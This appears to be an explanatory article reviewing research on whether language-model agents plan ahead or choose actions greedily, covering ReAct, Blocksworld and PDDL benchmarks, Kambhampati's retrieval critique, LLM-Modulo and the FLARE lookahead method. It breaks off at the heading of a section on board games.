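# Whether Language-Model Agents Plan Ahead or Improvise Step by Step

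## What planning ahead means and how a language-model agent acts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, and letting it act repeatedly until it finishes a task. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and researchers disagree about what makes them coherent. Some think that agents choose an overall approach early and follow it. Others think that agents repeatedly choose a plausible next action, and that the resulting sequence is often sensible. The disagreement is hard to state because "planning" can mean several things.

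### The agent loop

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to migrate the live orders database to a new layout in which every order must have a currency. All existing orders are in Turkish lira. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small models almost exactly this task in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model a prompt with the request and a description of each available tool. The model writes text that can include a tool call, such as a command that lists the columns of the orders table. The harness runs the command, adds the model's text and the command's output to the prompt, and sends it all back for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, contrasts agents, in which the model's output determines what happens next, with "workflows",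 in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit. Kaya and colleagues allowed 15 turns and ten minutes, and gave their agent tools to run database statements, list the database's contents and file a report. Of their 9,468 runs, 6,630 ended with a report and 1,984 ran out of turns. A run's trajectory is the complete record of its observations, text and actions, in order. An agent's policy is the rule that maps the current situation to the next action. In a language-model agent, the model's trained parameters encode this rule, and nobody has written it down.

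Nothing carries over from one call of the model to the next except what the harness puts back into the prompt, so the prompt grows with every action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, notes that a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls and can exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. An aim from step 3 can therefore shape step 90 only if the prompt still contains it, or if the model arrives at the same aim again from the text that remains.

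The most common design for the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the agent draws its next action from a policy conditioned on its context, which contains all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions to include any piece of language, and calls these new actions thoughts. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation; it only adds to the context used to choose the next action. In the migration, a thought might note that the table already holds rows, so the new column needs values before the database can require them. Thoughts can also split a goal into parts, pick out the relevant line of a long output, or revise a plan after an error. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. For long household tasks in a text game, they let it write thoughts at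 any point.

A ReAct loop allows the model to plan but doesn't require it to, and nothing in the loop ensures that the next action follows from the last thought. Yao and colleagues themselves reported that the model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the method's gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and that the interleaved thoughts contributed little. The models in that work are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a sensible thought caused the sensible action that followed it.

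### Four things that people call planning

In the most literal sense, an agent plans when it writes down a sequence of future actions or subgoals before carrying them out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) sorts these plans into four types. A predefined plan stays fixed throughout, a sequential plan changes after each result, a hierarchical plan has a coordinating agent assign subgoals to workers, and the fourth type uses search. A migration agent that starts by writing an eight-item to-do list has planned in this sense, even if it stops following the list after the first item.

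In search, which does not require a to-do list, the agent generates several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and compares the predictions before acting. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes one version. A language model proposes a handful of promising actions, and a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment, predicts the result of each. The language model then picks the action whose predicted result best serves the goal, and the agent executes it. With five candidates, this takes seven model calls per step, compared with one for plain ReAct. An ordinary ReAct loop has no stage for predicting and comparing results, although a model may do something similar within its written reasoning.

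People also say that an agent plans when it holds an intention, meaning that an early decision governs what it does later. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) define this more precisely in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They ask a model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that plans has "rabbit" or "habit" in place before it starts the second line and builds the line towards that word, whereas a model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Their definition requires that the model represent the later word internally early on, and that suppressing this representation change the words in between as well as the last one. By the same standard, an intention to keep a copy of the old table until the tests pass in the migration would count as planning only if it shaped the steps along the way.

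In the last and loosest sense of planning, an agent acts as though it had looked ahead because training has given it habits that suit what comes later. Many migration guides recommend making a backup first, and a model trained on them may produce the backup command first without representing any disaster that the backup would prevent. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as planning done offline and stored in the model's parameters. Whether to call that planning is partly a matter of taste, but an agent can do good work without planning at all. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) compares systems for converting databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL and reports that a program that only copied the nearest stored example performed better than every system based on a language model.

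### Greedy choice, lookahead, horizon and commitment

An agent chooses greedily when it takes the action that scores best at the current step without examining later steps. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, a greedy agent in state *s* takes the action *a* with the highest *r*(*s*, *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*)), where *T* gives the next state and *r* scores that single step. But performance on the task depends on the sum of *r* over the whole trajectory. Lookahead means judging an action by the later situations it leads to before taking it, and the planning horizon is how many steps ahead the agent looks.

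In an invented example, thirty tests check the finished migration, ten for the table's layout and twenty for its data. The agent scores each action by how many more tests pass immediately after it.

| First action | Tests gained at once | Tests gained by the best next action |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the table and create an empty one in the new layout | 10 | 0 |
| Add a currency column that may stay empty | 0 | 20 |

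A greedy agent drops the table and deletes its rows. The twenty data tests can then pass only if someone has prepared a backup, since PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite offered no other way to undo a committed mistake in Kaya and colleagues' experiments. An agent with a horizon of two steps compares 10 tests with 20 and adds the column instead. An agent with a horizon of three steps also counts the last ten tests, which pass once the column is filled and the agent makes it compulsory.

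How well greedy choice works depends on the score it uses. If the score for dropping the table had already included the loss of the rows, the top-scoring action would have been the right one, with no lookahead. A model trained on the outcomes of many migrations might produce a score like that, and much of the dispute about agents is over whether it does. Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score accounts for later consequences, and they prove that greedy choice can then do arbitrarily badly.

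Commitment is separate from horizon and concerns how much of a plan an agent settles before it acts and looks again. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare two extremes among agents that cannot see their whole environment. An aggressive agent fills every gap in its knowledge with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. A conservative agent relies on what it has observed, plans as far as a nearby subgoal, and then extends the plan. With the shop's database, the aggressive agent would write one long script based on a guess about the table's layout, while the conservative agent would inspect the table before continuing. An agent may also look many steps ahead but commit to only one, replanning after each result, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Frequent changes of plan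 are therefore not evidence that an agent lacks foresight.

### Two trajectories with one result

Picture two agents at work on the shop's PostgreSQL database.

One agent first reads the table's layout and searches the shop's code for every place that creates an order. It writes a list: copy the table, add an optional currency column, fill it with lira, change the checkout code so that new orders include a currency, make the column required, run the tests, delete the copy. It follows the list in order, and the tests pass.

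The other agent immediately tries to add a required currency column. PostgreSQL returns an error because the existing rows would have no value in it. The agent instead adds the column as optional, fills it, and then makes it required. The tests fail because the checkout code still creates orders without a currency. The agent corrects the code and the tests pass.

Both agents end with identical databases and code, so anyone who grades only the end state will give both full marks. But the improvising agent's trajectory included a period when customers could not place orders, after it made the column required and before it updated the code.

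The trajectories still do not show how either agent arrived at its actions. The tidy one is equally consistent with an agent that worked out the dependencies between steps and one that reproduced the standard recipe for adding a required column, including the list. An agent that had thought ahead could also have produced the untidy one, though it looks improvised. A failed statement of this kind leaves a PostgreSQL table unchanged, so such an agent might reasonably try the shorter method first.

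In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) describes an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have weighed both paths, used a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed a local rule, and the left turn looks the same in each case. Sion calls this behavioural underdetermination, meaning that the visible choice does not show which process produced it. Experiments often run into this problem. Huang and colleagues found that aggressive and conservative agents reached similar success rates and could be distinguished only by their numbers of failed attempts and model calls. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's small Gemma-2-2B can both finish the "grab it" couplet with a rhyme. Interventions on the models' internal activations suggest that Haiku has candidate rhymes ready before the line begins, but Nainani and colleagues found no such sign in Gemma.

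Researchers can learn more about whether an agent plans ahead by building tasks in which the usual action differs from the one an agent would choose after considering the consequences. If the usual first step of a migration would break a later step in a particular database, an agent that follows familiar procedures should make that mistake more often than one that checks consequences. Researchers can also change an agent's written plan halfway through a run and see whether its actions change too.

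### Blocksworld, PDDL and checking a plan

A database migration is a messy test of planning because people can disagree about whether the result is right. Planning researchers therefore prefer puzzles that they can specify completely, and they write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain that a PDDL puzzle consists of a domain file and a task file. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them (called predicates) and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

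The best-known domain is Blocksworld: blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A state is simply the list of facts that are true at that moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. Stacking one block on another looks like this:

```
(:action stack
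  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand must be holding *x*, and *y* must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, the hand is empty, and *y* is no longer clear.

Take a puzzle with three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A greedy solver that goes straight for either half of the goal gets into trouble. B can go on C at once, but that buries A under two blocks. Moving C aside and putting A on B achieves the other half, and then B cannot move to C until A comes off again. The following plan avoids both detours:

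| Action | Facts that must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Hand holds C; A clear |
| Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C on the table and clear; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B on the table and clear, hand empty | Hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C clear | B on C; B clear; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on the table and clear, hand empty | Hand holds A |
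| Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | A on B; hand empty |

A validator follows the procedure shown in this table. It starts from the initial facts and takes the actions one at a time, checking that every precondition is among the current facts before updating them. If a precondition is missing, it rejects the plan. For example, it would reject a plan that began with "pick up A", because C is on top of A. After the last action, it checks that the goal facts hold. Corrêa and colleagues run every plan from a language model through a validator called VAL and discard those that fail. This check is needed because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. Language models are also not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

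One could write the shop's migration in the same form. "Make the currency column compulsory" would have the precondition that every order has a currency. PostgreSQL enforces that precondition itself, which is why the improvising agent's first statement failed. Validation doesn't check whether the goal is complete, so if the goal mentions the new column but not the existing rows, a plan that drops the table and rebuilds it empty is valid.

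A validator's verdict also doesn't show how the plan was produced. When Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning text of Google's Gemini models on Blocksworld, they often found a well-known recipe: put every block on the table, then build the goal tower from the bottom up. Applied to the three-block puzzle, the recipe produces the six actions above, in the same order. A classical planner, a program that searches the formal model for a valid sequence of actions, can find the same six by comparing alternatives, and VAL would accept them from either source.

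## The view that language models retrieve plans and cannot construct them

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University argue that language models sometimes produce valid plans because their training data contained very similar ones. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a language model as an enormous memory with no guarantee of accuracy. When a user asks for a plan, the model produces text that resembles plans in its training data, which the paper calls approximate retrieval. The text usually looks right, but nothing in the process ensures that each action will be possible at its point in the plan.

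In their account, planning takes knowledge of the available actions, what each one requires and changes, and the standard recipes for common goals. It also takes assembly, which means choosing and ordering actions so that no step blocks or undoes another. They accept that language models have plenty of knowledge but deny that the models can do the assembly. In the three-block puzzle, for example, the hard part is noticing that stacking B on C too early buries A.

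Kambhampati and colleagues think that most claims of planning ability come from settings where the model has to assemble little of a plan. A wedding plan, for example, can look excellent because nobody executes it line by line. In other demonstrations, the task has only one subgoal, the agent can undo any mistake, or a person does the planning by pointing out errors until the plan works.

They also argue that a model cannot be reasoning in any principled way, because it takes the same time to produce its next token whether the question is trivial or requires an unbounded search. This argument has force for a single token, but much less for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering. They replied in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training change the original problem.

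### PlanBench and the 600 Blocksworld problems

On everyday tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving a plan. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests models on formal puzzles. One program generates random problems in Blocksworld and in Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities, and another translates the problems into English. Each prompt states all the rules, gives a solved example and poses a new problem, and a validator checks the answer. The roughly 26,250 prompts cover eight abilities, including finding the optimal plan, predicting the result of a plan and replanning after an unexpected change.

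In one of their examples, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough, but GPT-4 used six because it also moved the red block to the table. The plan is valid, and the two extra actions fit a method that Corrêa and colleagues later found in Gemini's reasoning text, which puts every block on the table before building anything.

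Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models one attempt at each of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With an English prompt and one solved example, GPT-3 solved 6, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. GPT-4 also solved 28 of 200 Logistics problems. The researchers gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

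They then tested GPT-4's plans under easier rules to find the source of its errors. In one version, actions no longer removed any facts, so a block stayed clear even with another on top of it. In another, actions had no preconditions. Even with both changes, about 39% of the plans failed. Under those rules, a plan can fail only if at least one goal fact is never produced by any of its steps, so many of GPT-4's errors were more basic than the failures to fit steps together that the theory emphasises.

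GPT-3 scored 122 of 600 after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems and their plans. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning had limited value, though the score was about twenty times the model's earlier one.

### The renamed puzzle

The group's most distinctive experiment changed nothing about Blocksworld except the names. In the "Mystery" version, picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", "on the table" became "planet" and "hand empty" became "harmony". The stacking action looks like this:

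```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
```

A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so it makes no difference whether a precondition is called "clear" or "province". Swapping the names turns any plan for one version of a puzzle into a plan for the other, so the two versions are equally hard. Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.

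Renaming the terms in a planning problem should hurt a system that retrieves plans, because its matches depend on wording. The web contains a great deal about stacking blocks and very little about overcoming one object with another to restore harmony. An article in *Communications of the ACM* compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned about a candidate's analytical skill, but interviewers now mostly learn who has studied common interview questions.

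GPT-4's scores fell sharply. The table gives the number of problems it solved out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a version with random strings for names, and a chain-of-thought prompt with a worked example that listed the state of the blocks after every action.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
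| English, one example with state tracking | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not reported |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not reported |

This is strong evidence that GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld depended on the familiar names, but weaker evidence about what the model lacked. Misleading words can interfere with a person's reasoning too, and the volunteers saw only the ordinary version. Random names remove that interference, and GPT-4 still solved almost nothing with them. A pass would also be hard to interpret, because a model might translate the disguise back into blocks and use a familiar method, or it might have trained on published copies of the Mystery puzzle.

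The group also tested how close GPT-4's plans were to working. They gave the plans it had written from the English prompt with one example to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft plan and repairs any flaws. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. In the Mystery version it needed 16.1, slightly more than from an empty plan. This fits the idea of approximate retrieval well, since the model's drafts helped only when the names were familiar.

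### Objections about prompts and people

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, list the replies that negative results usually attract. One is that no good prompt engineer would have put the question that way. The table is partial evidence against this, since the prompts with solved examples and state tracking scored no more than 36% on ordinary Blocksworld. But GPT-4's score fell by half or more when the same problems were written in PDDL. Valmeekam and colleagues can fairly respond that a system working from the rules shouldn't be so sensitive to notation. Stechly and colleagues add that people tend to call a prompt good once it has produced the result they wanted.

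In ordinary Blocksworld, 78% of volunteers succeeded, which is evidence against another reply, that an untrained person would fail too. However, each volunteer attempted only one problem.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues reject the argument that a model that plans poorly could still reach a correct plan by criticising its own proposals and trying again. This argument assumes that checking is easier than planning, because checking a Blocksworld plan takes one pass through its steps, whereas finding one may require a search. They reply that a problem's difficulty matters to a system that computes the answer but not to one that retrieves it, and that a model that has seen many correct answers has not necessarily seen many corrections.

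*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that the model correctly judged 61 of 100 Blocksworld plans and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. The second figure overstates how often the model accepts invalid plans, because the critique loop stopped once the model accepted a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had approved. Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it accepted 19% of the invalid ones and rejected 15% of the valid ones.

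They then compared complete systems on 100 problems of each type. The problems came from the two versions of Blocksworld, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. A sound checker, which is a program that never accepts a wrong answer, tested the answers. It could report the first error in an answer it rejected, or the researchers could repeat the same question up to 25 times until it accepted an answer.

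| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports first error | Up to 25 attempts, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, which explains how checking could make things worse. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from having many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback hardly matters. Their Blocksworld results don't fit that well, since reporting the first error to the model beat 25 attempts without feedback by 15 percentage points. Self-checking also raised the Blocksworld score from 40% to 55%, so the results don't support a flat claim that models can't improve by self-criticism. *Enhancing LLM Planning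 Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues that they can. In its method, the model works through a plan and concludes that it is correct, is wrong or does not reach the goal.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues think language models can still be useful for planning. In their proposed design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and external critics check it. Hard critics check things with a definite answer, such as preconditions, budgets and unit tests. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess style or preferences. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every hard critic approves the plan. People help to write the rules once for each domain and to clarify the goal once for each problem, but they take no part in the loop.

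Any plan the loop outputs is correct by the critics' rules, however unreliable the model is. But the loop may never output one, because the model still has to generate a valid plan at some point. For the shop's migration, the hard critics might run a proposed script on a copy of the database, then count the rows and test the checkout.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed at first, with VAL as the critic and at most 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 Logistics problems, but only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version of Blocksworld. Kambhampati and colleagues report a sixfold improvement on a travel-planning test, though the best earlier methods had a success rate of only 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. By contrast, 48 volunteers who saw GPT-4's suggestions did not do significantly better at Blocksworld than 49 who didn't.

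### What the view predicts for agents

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that enthusiasm for agents came from confusing acting with planning. A model can call tools without any assurance that the sequence of calls will reach the goal. They expect agents to look competent in what they call ergodic environments, where an agent can recover from any mistake, because feedback such as a PostgreSQL error message then serves as a check. They expect trouble when subgoals interfere with each other and an early action can't be undone. The view also implies that agents should do worse when a familiar task has unfamiliar names or rules, and that a sound external check should help more than extra written reasoning.

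One could object that we can learn little from Blocksworld about agents that book travel or repair code. Stechly and colleagues reply that any real test of reasoning must require the abilities that formal puzzles isolate, or it tests only recall. Formal puzzles also allow endless new problems with undisputed answers. These are good reasons to use them, but they don't show how often an agent's work requires constructing a plan. If most mistakes in a code repository are easy to reverse, an agent could fail at Mystery Blocksworld and still be very useful.

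### The position since 2025

Reasoning models did far better on these puzzles, and the group's emphasis has changed. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) credit such models with leading recent advances in planning. The abstract and conclusion neither repeat nor withdraw the claim that language models cannot plan. The researchers attribute the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem, an external program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In their terms, this builds the checker's signal into the model's parameters, much as if the LLM-Modulo loop ran during training instead of when the model is used.

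Under this explanation, external checkers remain important, but the group gives up much of its earlier position. In 2024 it said that language models could not plan by themselves and that fine-tuning made little difference. A trained reasoning model can now produce valid plans with no checker present. Those plans come without a guarantee, and the group still recommends external checks wherever trust matters. It has not settled whether the trained ability counts as retrieval. The Audible listing for *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a podcast interview with Kambhampati, includes the question of whether this kind of training yields reasoning or case-based retrieval.

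Their firmest claim now concerns the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam and Kambhampati trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to find paths through mazes. The training text included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check every step the models wrote. Models trained on correct steps sometimes reached the right path through invalid ones. Models trained on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze did about as well, and better on unfamiliar mazes. Further reinforcement learning improved the answers without necessarily making the steps more valid. These were specialised models trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to large commercial ones, but it shows that useful intermediate text need not be a record of search.

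Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from this scepticism. A thought only has to help the model, but a database call has to be one the database can interpret, and its effects may be permanent. They regard such calls as commitments and propose checking them while the agent runs.

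## The view that agents choose greedily, one step at a time

Kambhampati and colleagues attribute bad plans to what a language model retrieves, whereas Wang and colleagues, in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, attribute them to how an agent chooses its actions. In their view, an agent that thinks briefly, acts and thinks again picks whichever action looks best at the time. They argue that this works well enough on short tasks but fails on long ones, where the value of an early action depends on what happens much later. Such an agent could know everything about its situation and still fail, because it never uses that knowledge to compare the futures its actions could lead to.

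### The greedy policy

The argument is mathematical and assumes a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The return of a trajectory τ, written *R*(τ), is the sum of the rewards *r* over its *H* steps.

The agent doesn't know this sum when it chooses. It has only a step score *u*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of how promising action *a* looks in state *s*, and the greedy policy takes the action with the highest *u*. Wang and colleagues use one number for both the reward and the score in their experiments, but treat them as separate quantities in their proofs.

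In a ReAct loop, the agent compares the available actions in a written thought and chooses one. Wang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to scoring each action and taking the highest-scoring one.

### Three propositions

Suppose an agent has two actions and one step to follow.

| Action | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A greedy agent compares 3 with 1, takes A and ends with 3. An agent that looks one step further compares 3 with 1 + 10 = 11 and takes B. The greedy agent ends with 8 less. If the 10 becomes some larger number *M*, the greedy agent still takes A and ends with *M* − 2 less, so its loss has no upper limit.

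Wang and colleagues' first proposition is the general version. For any horizon *H* of at least 2 and any positive *M*, there is a deterministic environment in which

```
R(τ*) − R(τ_greedy) ≥ M
```

where τ* is the best possible trajectory. Their proof uses two actions that both pay nothing at first. The step score favours one of them, and the other pays *M* a step later.

Beam search, which keeps several partial paths, extends them all and drops those with the lowest scores so far, prevents only some of these failures. A beam of two solves the example, because it keeps both A and B until the 10 appears. But if a third action, C, scores the same as A, the beam keeps A and C and drops B. Wang and colleagues' second proposition is that every beam width has an environment in which it fails. For a beam of width *w*, they build one with *w* + 1 decoys that score 1 and a good action that scores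 0, so the decoys fill the beam. Even a beam that kept every path would fail there, because it would rank finished paths by the same scores, which put the decoys ahead by 1 to 0.

The third proposition is that one step of lookahead can succeed where greedy choice and beam search both fail. In the environment from the first proof, the agent adds the next reward to each action's value, gets 0 for one and *M* for the other, and chooses correctly. This doesn't mean that one step is always enough, and an appendix to the paper gives the limit. If an agent adds up the next *k* rewards and ignores everything beyond them, there are environments in which

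```
R(τ*) − R(τ_k) ≥ R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋
```

Here *R_max* is the largest reward a single step can give, and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 31 steps, an agent that counts two rewards ahead can lose 10 *R_max*, and one that counts five ahead can lose 5 *R_max*. The construction places each reward one step further ahead than the agent counts.

All of these are worst cases. They prove that bad environments exist, and only experiments can show how often an agent meets one.

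### Questions as walks through a graph

Wang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which named links join people, places and things. To answer a question such as "What is the currency of the country where Orhan Pamuk was born?", an agent starts at Pamuk's entry and follows "place of birth" to Istanbul, "country" to Turkey and "currency" to the lira. Following "awards" instead would lead towards the Swedish krona, though that link might look promising because prize money comes in a currency.

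The questions came from three standard collections, including ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), whose questions typically need two to four links, and WebQSP, whose questions need one or two. For every question, the researchers gave the agent a portion of the graph that contained a path to the right answer and showed it every link it could follow from its current position, so missing information can't explain why it chose a wrong link.

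They then changed only how the agent chose the next link. The single-step agent took the link with the best score. Beam search kept eight paths. Shallow lookahead followed each candidate for two steps, choosing greedily after the first.

Their own method, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), searches more thoroughly before each move. The language model proposes up to eight links, and the program simulates 16 paths of at most three steps. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the link with the highest value of

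```
Q(s, a) + 1.4 × √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )
```

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that used the link, and *N* counts visits, so the second term favours links that the program has rarely tried. The language model compares whole simulated paths and scores them. The program passes each path's score back to every link on it, and the agent follows the link with the best average. It then searches again from its new position before following another link.

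Wang and colleagues marked certain first links as myopic traps to measure early mistakes. A trap has one of the best step scores but leads somewhere much worse than another available link does, such as a region from which the answer can't be reached. Every question also had at least one safe first link with a valid path to the answer. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent began with a trap, and how often it still reached the right answer after it first left the best paths.

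| Method | Trap first, CWQ | Trap first, WebQSP | Recovered, CWQ | Recovered, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56.3% | 51.8% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 69.9% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Shallow lookahead | 24.7% | 18.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 14.6% | 29.6% | 31.7% |

The single-step agent went wrong on its first step in more than half the questions and rarely recovered. Beam search chose traps even more often. Wang and colleagues think adding up scores across steps amplifies whatever misleads the agent.

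Accuracy moved the same way. Averaged over two existing agent frameworks and four models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o), accuracy rose with FLARE from 59.8% to 71.8% on CWQ and from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP. Llama 8B with FLARE beat single-step GPT-4o in three of the four comparisons on these two collections and came within 0.1 points of it in the fourth. Giving the single-step agent a larger token budget barely helped.

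An action counts as a trap only if it ranks near the top by step score, so an agent that always takes the top-scoring action is bound to choose many traps. The 56% trap rate shows that the scores were often misleading, but it isn't independent evidence that the agent was greedy, since the researchers had programmed it to be.

These walks are also short enough that three simulated steps cover the whole route for most of the questions, so FLARE mostly shows the advantage of judging a complete route over judging its first link. On a coding task of 300 actions, three steps would cover 1% of them, and by Wang and colleagues' bound, an agent looking three steps ahead could miss 74 of the largest rewards.

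### When the score already includes the future

The propositions depend on a step score that ignores what comes later. Suppose that the agent in the first example assigns A a score of 3 and B a score of 11. It now takes B without simulating anything, because its scores are the totals from the table. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the optimal action value, *Q**:

```
Q*(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + the highest Q*(s′, a′) over the next actions a′
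```

where *s′* is the state that follows. For B, this is 1 + 10. An agent that always takes the action with the highest *Q** achieves the best possible return on a task of any length, and it is greedy at every step. So greedy choice isn't itself the fault.

The score doesn't have to be perfect either. The two totals differ by 8, so the agent still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than 4. But if every score is within ε of the true value, a single choice can fall short of the best one by up to 2ε, and a run of *H* steps can fall short of the best run by up to 2ε*H*, so a score that works well over ten steps may do badly over three hundred.

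Training could produce a score that estimates long-run value. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang et al., 2026) analyses two methods, one of which, Q-learning, teaches a model to make this estimate. Wang and colleagues, in the separate paper on greedy agents, don't deny this possibility, since they regard reinforcement learning as offline planning.

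Wang and colleagues understate how strongly their results in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, support the reply. On 200 tasks, an ordinary ReAct agent completed 61.3% and ReAct with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and wrote out its thinking completed 77.4%, less than one task behind FLARE, without any explicit search. Wang and colleagues credit this agent with partial lookahead. They may be right, but then the line between reasoning and planning is no longer sharp.

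*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* studies models that write complete plans, and it offers evidence for both sides. Prompting a model to reason step by step made more of its plans executable, meaning that each action was possible when its turn came, but had limited success in making whole plans valid. This is roughly what one would expect if written reasoning improves the next step more than the plan as a whole. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, especially on longer problems.

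### Finding or stipulation?

Wang and colleagues assume in their proofs that step-by-step reasoning is greedy. They pick a score that ranks the wrong action highest and show that following it goes badly. In the graph experiments, the choices are greedy because the program has the model score links and then takes the best one. Neither the proofs nor the experiments show how a model behaves when it can write whatever it likes before acting.

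An agent working on a shop's database might write, in an ordinary thought, that making the currency column required now would break the checkout, so it should update the code first. This is lookahead by any reasonable definition.

Still, the experiments show that, for these models and questions, the step scores did not fully reflect long-run value. If they had, FLARE's simulations would have added little, but they added about 12 points on each collection. Some of that gain could come from averaging many judgements, which reduces noise, but beam search also made more judgements and gained only about 4 points.

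This is much less certain for current agents. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by today's standards, and all four models date from 2024 and answer without first writing a long chain of thought, as reasoning models do. Size alone didn't remove the problem, since on CWQ FLARE helped GPT-4o slightly more than it helped Llama 8B in both frameworks. But none of the four had the kind of training that the reply is about. Adding FLARE to a current reasoning model and measuring the gain would test this directly.

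### Reasoning models at a board game

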